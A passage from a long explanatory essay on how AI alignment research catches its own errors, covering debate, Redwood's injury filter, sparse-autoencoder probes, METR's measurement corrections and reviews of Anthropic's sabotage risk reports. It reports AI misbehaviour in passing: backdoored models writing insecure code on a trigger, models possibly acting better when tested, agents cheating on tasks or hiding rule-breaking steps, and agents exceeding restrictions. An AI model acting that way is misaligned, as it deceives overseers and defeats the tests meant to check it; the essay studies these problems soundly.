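They found no rule to stop one trick, which they call an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. She picks another statement, A, that has an even chance of being true, and argues that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these steps must be wrong (the first if A is false, the second if A is true), but neither she nor her opponent knows which. She then defends each step in the same way, which gives four steps with one mistake. After ten rounds she has 1,024 steps, and still only one is wrong. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding the mistake.

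The honest debater knows that F is false but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument, and the judge can't easily tell the two apart. Honest arguments can also be very long. For one physics problem, the honest side had written out less than half of its argument after about 30 steps.

Trying harder may not help the honest debater either. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. In a slightly simplified version, a dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors by picking a number X and arguing that the smaller factor is neither below X nor above it. An opponent who could always tell which half of the argument was false could find the factor by halving the range about a thousand times, but nobody knows a practical way to factor a number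 this large. They don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard, but they were more worried about the physics problems, where dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones.

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano called the original hope for debate, a method Christiano had helped propose two and a half years earlier, "overly optimistic". They now thought that people could trust a debate only when the debaters had enough computing power to check the whole argument. Irving and others had already warned that finding the best reply might take too much computation, and the experiments showed that people could exploit this difficulty in ordinary language.

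A year later Christiano published his work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), but others continued working on debate. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explained in 2024 why natural ways of splitting a problem into smaller ones run into the same problem. In 2025 Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a repair called prover-estimator debate. The prover breaks a claim into smaller claims. The estimator gives the probability that each is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. In the example with 1,024 steps, the estimator can give each step a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the mistake is either, so it can't profitably challenge any of these probabilities.

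The paper proves that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as the opponent, but only if the honest argument is "stable", meaning that small changes in the probabilities don't change the conclusion. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue similarly turned a hidden assumption into an explicit condition of his theorem. Nobody has shown that the important questions have stable arguments, or that training would actually produce AIs that debate as the proof requires. One researcher admired the mathematics but thought it should not much change anyone's view of the original problem. Another answered that the problem now only limits which honest arguments can win, and no longer helps dishonest ones.

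### A filter for violent stories

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to train an AI that would almost never make one kind of mistake. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, who presented the work at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, had a language model continue short stories and built a filter to reject any continuation in which someone got hurt. They used a method called adversarial training, in which they paid people to write continuations with injuries that the filter would miss, gave them software to help, and trained the filter on what they wrote.

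Redwood announced the results in May 2022. Injuries appeared in 2.5 per cent of the original continuations. A strict filter cut this to 0.003 per cent before adversarial training and 0.002 per cent afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. People using the software needed 13 minutes to find a failure before the training and 26 minutes after. Redwood nevertheless described the work as progress towards techniques that might make AIs much less likely to deceive their developers.

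Readers soon asked whether the training had achieved much, since it had only doubled the effort an attack required. One also questioned Redwood's cost comparison, which put finding a failure at about $8 for people using its software and $10,000 for checking stories at random. People who deliberately look for failures find them much faster than random checks do, even without software. When Redwood compared people searching with and without the software, the software made them about twice as fast.

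In September 2022 Redwood Research wrote that the tone of its announcement about a filter for detecting descriptions of injury had been "too positive" and that it regretted giving a misleading impression. One of its researchers had taken about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave it a 0.1 per cent chance of describing an injury. Redwood had also found that the filter barely learned from the adversarial examples in its training data. With an ordinary cut-off instead of the strict one, it passed more than 99 per cent of a new set of such examples as harmless, though people had labelled 79 per cent of the similar training examples as describing injuries.

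Redwood blamed some of this on its own instructions. It had told people to write passages that included an injury but that the filter would rate as harmless with the highest possible confidence, so they wrote borderline cases. One passage only hinted that somebody had slit a throat the day before. The filter was therefore trained on few of the blatant injuries that mattered most.

Redwood took back its claim of success but didn't conclude that adversarial training fails, because it thought it had made too many mistakes for the project to count as a good negative result. It then moved on to simpler tasks. An adviser later wrote that this work also made less progress than hoped, and that Redwood took several months to stop it when one or two should have been enough to decide.

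The correction was easy for readers to find, because Redwood put a notice at the top of the original announcement.

### A favourite tool and a simple rival

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had more invested in its proposal. In 2024 it released a large public collection of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are tools for studying what happens inside a language model. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, and an SAE learns to rewrite that list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for a concept people recognize, such as violence or flattery.

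In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported a test of this hope. They reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious tasks later, the SAEs should already do something useful that simpler methods could not. The task they chose was detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts, some with "jailbreaks" (wording designed to get past a model's safeguards). They then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources with different jailbreaks, as well as harmless requests that looked harmful.

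The baseline was a linear probe, a simple method that multiplies each number in the model's list by a weight and adds up the results. The team expected detectors based on a few SAE entries to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they would rely on relevant concepts rather than accidental patterns in the training data. A detector scores 1 if it always rates harmful prompts above harmless ones, and guessing would score 0.5.

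| Detector | Familiar prompts | Unfamiliar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.0 | Above 0.999 |
| One SAE entry | Could not fit even the training data | Well below the probe |
| About 20 SAE entries | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the probe |
| Linear probe given the SAE's version of the list | 0.998 | About 0.95 |

The last row suggests that SAEs lose information needed for the task. On unfamiliar prompts, a probe that used the SAE's version misranked about 5% of pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, while the ordinary probe misranked fewer than 0.1%.

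One obvious possible explanation was that the original SAEs had not been trained on real conversations with the model. The team trained them further on conversations, but this closed only about half of the gap. The SAEs did help the team discover that only the harmless training prompts included questions, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this clue, which probably helped the linear probe too and made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

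Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could spot such clues about as well as sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Two of these researchers also belonged to the DeepMind team. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, says the researchers wanted SAEs to win and were repeatedly "tricked" by promising results. Each time they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against, the SAEs' advantage disappeared. Their final results were much more negative than those they had posted a few months earlier.

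Smith and colleagues put basic SAE research aside for now and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still recommended SAEs for exploring data and debugging models. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment didn't test the main claim for SAEs. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not beat a linear probe at this task, because a detector that uses only a few concepts doesn't necessarily work better on new data. If so, the result is stronger evidence about the usefulness of interpretability in general than about SAEs.

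The team's partial answer was that it had changed course because of more than one experiment. Other groups had failed to make SAEs useful in other tasks, and most of the successes seemed contrived. A large gap also suggested that SAEs were missing an important concept. But the team conceded it was now less sure that even an ideal SAE should have performed best. Marks may be right about the experiment, but the wider evidence still counts against the most ambitious hopes for SAEs.

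Marks also agreed that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts probably had "a big update to make". He volunteered a weakness in his own evidence. He had used SAEs to stop a model from relying on gender when guessing people's professions from their biographies, but simply deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. This made him less confident that his method would succeed on harder problems.

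### Errors in the measurements

METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It predicts that a model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that METR added the model Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February 2026 and corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March.

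METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the error in METR's time horizon estimates. METR assumes that a model's chance of completing a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It chooses the h and β that best fit the model's results, but the software also penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat.

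A flatter success curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length, which gives the model a longer time horizon. If a model completes 80 per cent of 70-minute tasks, its horizon is 11.8 hours when the curve's slope, β, is 0.6, but 14.5 hours when β is 0.55. This is most likely to overestimate the horizons of very capable models, because METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to show where their success falls off. Removing the penalty that flattened the curves lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent.

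METR then looked for other choices that might have distorted its results. It focused on Opus 4.6, its highest-scoring model at the time:

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| None, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | About 9 h |
| Allow for errors in the estimated task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use only the tasks that METR keeps private | 7 h 11 min |

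The second row is odd because giving the model extra successes shortens its horizon. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, and without them it falls more steeply. METR thinks most reasonable alternatives stay within its published margins of error, often a factor of two in each direction, but nearly all of them lower the headline figure.

METR had admitted other weaknesses before it found this mistake. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) disclosed that people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and METR had estimated the times for the rest. In a post for METR (2026), a main author of the original research complained that readers overstated how precise the measurements were.

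Outsiders had also criticized the measurements. *How to game the METR plot* pointed out that only 14 tasks fell between one and four hours, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to METR's public data. The curves described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. People who work with METR joined the discussion and corrected a mistake about its method, and the critic accepted the correction. Open data made this exchange possible, but the critic didn't mention the faulty penalty despite having studied METR's model closely.

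OpenAI has stopped recommending some coding tests that it used to endorse. In 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems checked by human developers. In February 2026, The Decoder reported, OpenAI published an audit and said the test no longer measured coding ability well. It had examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training. In July OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of another coding benchmark.

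These corrections probably hurt OpenAI and METR less than a failed method hurts the people who built it, because both organizations could offer a better test or calculation and continue their main work.

### Cases that nobody wrote up

| Proposal | Who raised the problem | Time until the correction | What its authors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI debate | Irving and others in theory, then Barnes and Christiano in experiments | About 2½ years | Debate, with an added condition from 2025 |
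| Injury filter | Readers, then Redwood | 4 months | Adversarial training, until later work stalled |
| SAEs | DeepMind's team and other groups | About 8 months after the team released its collection | SAEs as a tool for exploring data |
| Time horizons | METR, which didn't name the finder | 11 days for Opus 4.6 | The method, without the penalty |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's audit | About 18 months | Nothing, as it recommended other tests |

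In most of these cases the authors, or people close to them, did much of the work of finding the fault. But the table can't show how often alignment researchers correct themselves, because nobody has counted how many of their proposals failed. Five corrections would be a very good record if ten proposals had failed, but a rate of only 1 per cent if 500 had.

Researchers often drop an idea without publishing anything about it. MIRI announced in 2020 that the main research it had started in 2017 had largely failed. It had kept most of that work private, so outsiders learned that the ideas had failed but not why. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only one paper with evidence that SAEs don't help with practical tasks, although many groups were working on SAEs. Some of those groups had probably tried such tasks and not published their disappointing results.

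Unlike the psychologists who said they had no suitable place to publish their doubts, alignment researchers can post theirs on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where much of the field discusses its work. The DeepMind team posted its SAE results there as a set of "snippets" that it didn't think would make a good paper. A moderator promoted the post partly because it reported negative results, and a later reviewer praised Redwood for admitting that it had overstated its success. Such praise makes a correction more attractive, at least for groups whose work is already well known.

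### Is the field too easy on itself?

Alignment researchers may be harder on proposed solutions than on evidence that AI is dangerous. Someone who breaks a safety method usually confirms the field's main worry. Showing that a frightening experiment had a harmless explanation may be more uncomfortable. METR's correction partly went against the field's fears, because it made recent models look less capable, but none of the other cases clearly did.

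*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) argues that research on AI "scheming", or secretly pursuing goals that an AI's developers don't want, needs more of this kind of doubt. It compares the research with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. Trainers taught chimpanzees to sign and reported remarkable conversations. One chimpanzee, Washoe, is said to have signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, or just signed for the water and then for the bird.

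Herbert Terrace ran an ape language project with a chimpanzee called Nim, and at first thought that Nim could form sentences. When he studied his own videotapes, he saw that Nim was mostly copying signs his teachers had just made. He published this refutation of his earlier view in 1979, and it did a lot to end the excitement about ape language.

Summerfield and colleagues see similar habits in research on scheming. They think it relies too much on anecdotes, too readily attributes human motives to AIs and lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming. If an AI lies after a researcher tells it to achieve a goal no matter what, the researcher would have to repeat the test without that instruction to find out whether it prompted the lie. They also warn, in a passage quoted in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that "concerned researchers may be naturally prone to over-interpret".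 They add that a small group of overlapping authors, nearly all of whom expect very powerful AI soon, write most of the papers. They want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

The Hugging Face break-in was a real incident, not an anecdote from a staged test. But investigators still had to infer what the agents were trying to do, so the warning about reading human motives into an AI's behaviour applies here too.

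Transformer, a publication about AI, complains more broadly that many alignment researchers share friends, offices and funders, and publish on their own websites instead of sending their work to strangers for review. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to interpretability reinvent existing methods. When the AI researcher David Krueger asked people outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, and that they were too busy. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety research, is also Transformer's main funder, so it helps pay for criticism of the field.

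The researchers who defend these habits mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is "like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in machine learning is also poor, and some overworked reviewers use ChatGPT to write their reviews. LessWrong offers quick and detailed criticism, and its users vote each year on which older posts have held up. But most of these users belong to the same community, so their review doesn't resolve concerns about insularity.

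Redwood's injury filter offers some evidence for both sides. NeurIPS reviewers accepted the paper, while readers within the field, on the Alignment Forum, were asking whether the training had worked at all. Formal review would not have exposed the problem any sooner, but outside specialists might have prevented some of it. Redwood's critics thought it should have studied broken machine-learning defences more carefully before it started. Redwood's adviser defended the choice of project but admitted that the team had lost weeks to a difficulty already described in the literature.

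## Can an AI developer's own staff test its safety claims credibly?

A company that sells an AI model also tells customers and governments how dangerous the model is. Outsiders can test the model once it is on sale, but they can't see how the company trained it or what went wrong in internal tests. The best-informed critics therefore work for the company, which decides whether to act on what they find.

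### Employees who look for holes

In January 2024, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced an alignment stress-testing team led by Evan Hubinger. The team attacks the company's alignment methods and, if Anthropic's plans will not work, tries to show that. Other employees run the tests that the company's safety policy requires, and Hubinger's team examines whether those tests would reveal a real danger.

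In a talk called *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* (2024), Hubinger described the team as a "second line of defense". Under the policy then in force, which Anthropic has since rewritten, the team reviewed the company's reports on each model's capabilities and safeguards. The chief executive and another officer considered its feedback and made the final decision, so the team could advise against a release but not stop one.

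In one of its research projects, the team trained models to write insecure code when the prompt said it was the following year, then found that ordinary safety training did not remove the behavior. The team published this result even though it was unwelcome to Anthropic, which relies on such training. But the result also supported Anthropic's public position that advanced AI is dangerous. Publishing evidence that a particular Claude model was unsafe to sell would be a harder test of the team's independence.

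Much the same applies to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher wrote for colleagues and later adapted for the public. It argues that current models are fairly well aligned but that the hardest problems have not yet appeared. The author also lowers an earlier estimate of the chance that the first stage of training alone leads to catastrophe, from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. This is candid, but it concerns future AI in general rather than a product Anthropic was about to sell.

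### From draft to outside review

In 2025 Anthropic tried a more formal procedure. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Hubinger and Daniel Ziegler, the lead author of Redwood's paper on the injury filter, reviewed the report within the company, and METR, which measures AI time horizons, did an external review.

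METR has no financial relationship with Anthropic, according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project. METR (2025) interviewed key employees and read a draft of the internal review. METR and the internal reviewers agreed that the risk was very low but doubted some of the arguments. Bowman and colleagues say the exercise led them to revise their account of how sabotage might happen and to change some training practices. By the time they published in October, Anthropic had newer models, which the report covered only briefly.

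The next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, moved faster. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) gives the dates. Anthropic sent METR a draft on 11 February 2026, along with a draft of the stress-testing team's own review. METR asked more than two dozen questions and sent back its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic supplied a revised report on 3 March. METR reviewed both versions:

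| Anthropic's claim | METR on the first version | METR on the revised version | Problems with the reasoning after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals | Mostly agreed | Agreed | Minor |
| Its tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Agreed | Minor |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests | Uncertain | Uncertain | Significant |
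| Opus 4.6 would find ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Agreed | Agreed | Significant |
| The overall risk is very low but not negligible | Agreed | Agreed | Significant |

After the revision, METR withdrew two significant objections and six minor ones. One significant objection was that Anthropic had focused on dangerous goals arising from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success, although such goals might also arise earlier. The other was that the report should specify more clearly which capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in a testable form.

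METR still had two main objections. It thought that Anthropic had too little evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities, and that the model might behave differently when it recognized a test. METR also knew of low-severity misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, such as cheating on METR's tasks.

The second claim in the table offers little reassurance without the third. Finding no flaw, like failing to break a cipher you designed, is reassuring only if the search would probably have found a flaw if one existed. METR was uncertain whether Anthropic's tests would have found one.

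METR nevertheless accepted the overall conclusion, partly because customers had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging a model before release doesn't have this evidence.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of Opus 4.6 was a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it, and reported that none thought it could.

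At first, however, three had called this likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR's March review accepted that all five had changed their answers. When METR examined a second Anthropic report that used the same survey, it learned from Anthropic that one of the five, whom Anthropic had counted as a no, had never directly answered the question.

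METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes further problems with the survey. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40 per cent, Anthropic could have reported the same result. In the survey, Anthropic also told employees that their answers would help it decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and introduced the key question with a phrase about abilities "we don't expect to see".

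Anthropic followed up only on the answers that implied more risk. Suppose that three employees really think the model could replace a researcher and 13 do not. One of the three misreads the question and answers no, while two of the 13 misread it and answer yes, making four yeses. If the company talks only to those four, the two who misread the question change their answers, and it reports two yeses. The correct number is three, but the company never finds the mistaken no. Scientists who recheck only their disappointing results make the same mistake. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five employees it followed up with to change their minds, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

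METR also questioned what the survey could establish. An AI that couldn't fully replace researchers might still run all their experiments while people chose the direction, which could speed up AI development enough to be dangerous. METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported Opus 4.6 automating research in a key field.

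METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey. The miscount probably made no difference to the risk, but it was in the main evidence for an important claim, and it was found only because an outsider asked for details and Anthropic provided them. Anthropic had also told METR about faults in another experiment that had probably made Opus 4.6 look better at completing suspicious tasks unnoticed than it was. This left METR slightly less worried about that ability, but it also thought undiscovered errors elsewhere in the report were slightly more likely.

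An outside reviewer who relies on a company's answers can't easily tell whether the company is lying. After the 2025 review, METR acknowledged that it had taken many of Anthropic's answers on trust and that its methods would not withstand a developer determined to game them. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of any of these reviews, but it didn't. It let METR say publicly that the 2026 reviews were under way, so people might have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let companies remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

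### Arguing that a system is safe

Engineers who build aircraft, railways and nuclear plants often have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides an overall claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Anthropic's reports have a similar structure. Bowman and colleagues prefer the name "risk report" because they estimate the risk without claiming to have brought it below an agreed limit.

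People who set out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry into the loss, Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger. The people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and had treated the safety case largely as paperwork.

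An outside check had failed too. The Ministry of Defence had employed QinetiQ as an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had not read BAE's reports. METR did much more for Anthropic, but it relied on a few uneventful weeks of public use. That is the same kind of evidence as the Nimrod's 30 years of service, but much less of it.

Nancy Leveson, an expert on the safety of complex systems, argued in 2011 that engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe. Her objection is essentially Popper's, that people who look for confirmations usually find them. Supporters of safety cases have a reply. In 2015 John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein proposed that authors list what would defeat each claim, then try to rule those things out one at a time. Engineers call these possibilities defeaters. METR's objections to Anthropic's reports suggest several:

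| Claim | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Tests found no dangerous goals | The model recognizes tests and behaves better in them |
| Staff think the model can't replace a researcher | They would answer differently if the survey were neutral and offered more precise answers |
| The model is unlikely to sabotage research at other AI developers | Another major developer starts to use Claude on a large scale |

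The last row comes from Anthropic itself. In its 2025 report, Anthropic said the assessment depended on no other major developer using Claude at scale. The 2026 report left this condition out, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it. If the condition is in the report, readers can see when the argument no longer applies.

But the authors write the list, so it can leave out defeaters they didn't think of. The designers of the cipher SIKE, for example, would not have listed a theorem they had never connected with their work. A list of defeaters is most useful when hostile readers can add to it and the authors have to answer them.

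### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI paused much of its work on its most capable models after agents exceeded their restrictions, which made it pressing to decide what a company must show before it trains a model, not just before it sells one. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. A safety case for training cannot draw on any record of public use, and if OpenAI alone judges whether it is confident enough, the company making the safety case is again the one deciding whether it holds up.

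On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

An evaluator working inside the company could fix some of the weaknesses in METR's reviews. They might have read the five employees' replies instead of a summary, and raised objections while the company was still designing the survey. But after months among the staff, an evaluator may come to share their assumptions. It also matters who chooses and pays the evaluators, whether they can publish without permission, and whether the company must delay a release when they object. An evaluator with full access but no right to publish would be in much the same position as the stress-testing team.

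On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI and four other technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that covers internal controls and an external auditor. Nobody can enforce it in court.

Outsiders can at least check whether a developer has kept its specific public promises. The online post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* compares what Anthropic released about its model Claude Mythos with the company's safety policy. It alleges that the policy required Anthropic to publish a discussion of how the model affected the company's earlier risk reports. The dispute depends partly on how to read the policy, but the critic needed no inside access to raise it.

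### Could AI systems supply the criticism?

Human critics are scarce and slow, so some researchers hope that AI systems can do part of the work. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that searched for ways to make small language models behave better. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on ten problems, including deception and flattery. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one processor, checked the score and started again. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours.

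Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before seeing the result, and could not change the paper afterwards. Psychologists preregister studies for much the same reason. The score also made it hard to succeed by improving on just one test. If a method closes 81 per cent of the gap to a perfect score on one test but only 1 per cent on another, the ordinary average is 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean, which here is the square root of 0.81 × 0.01, or 9 per cent.

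The best methods closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception and 26 per cent for flattery. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best methods did better, but Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, while the agents learned from dozens of failures.

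The agents discarded most of what they proposed. This resembles very fast self-refutation, except that people had chosen the tests that refuted the proposals. If a test measures the wrong thing, agents trying to score well on it will not expose the mistake. METR's main doubts about Anthropic's reports concerned this kind of problem.

Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. The figure does not include any cheating they missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. If chance moves scores with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten identical submissions will be about 3 points too high on average. Psychologists who ran several analyses and reported the best one benefited from chance in the same way. Other agents hid a step that broke the rules.

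AI agents have done worse on questions without a ready-made score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors found both results inadequate and rejected them, so criticism at this level still came from humans. This evidence covers only two cases, and the original authors may have preferred their own approach.

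A model might be better at criticizing research than at producing it, as people seem to be. But models, like people, tend to be lenient towards their own arguments. Researchers have found that a model tends to judge the same work more favourably when it appears as the model's own earlier output than when it is new to the model. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that users of Claude Opus 4.5 noticed glaring problems that the model had not mentioned but identified at once when asked.

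Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that training can reward a model for not reporting faults in its own work, because reporting them lowers its score. Human authors face similar incentives, though a developer can change how it trains a model more easily than scientists can change how universities hire.

AI critics are probably most useful where a person can easily check their objections. If a model's output includes the objection that a survey table counts a missing answer as a no, an employee can check the replies in minutes. A model's assessment that a safety case has no serious gap is much harder to check, because a model that missed a gap would produce the same assessment. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test that shows whether a model is trustworthy enough to do safety research on its own.
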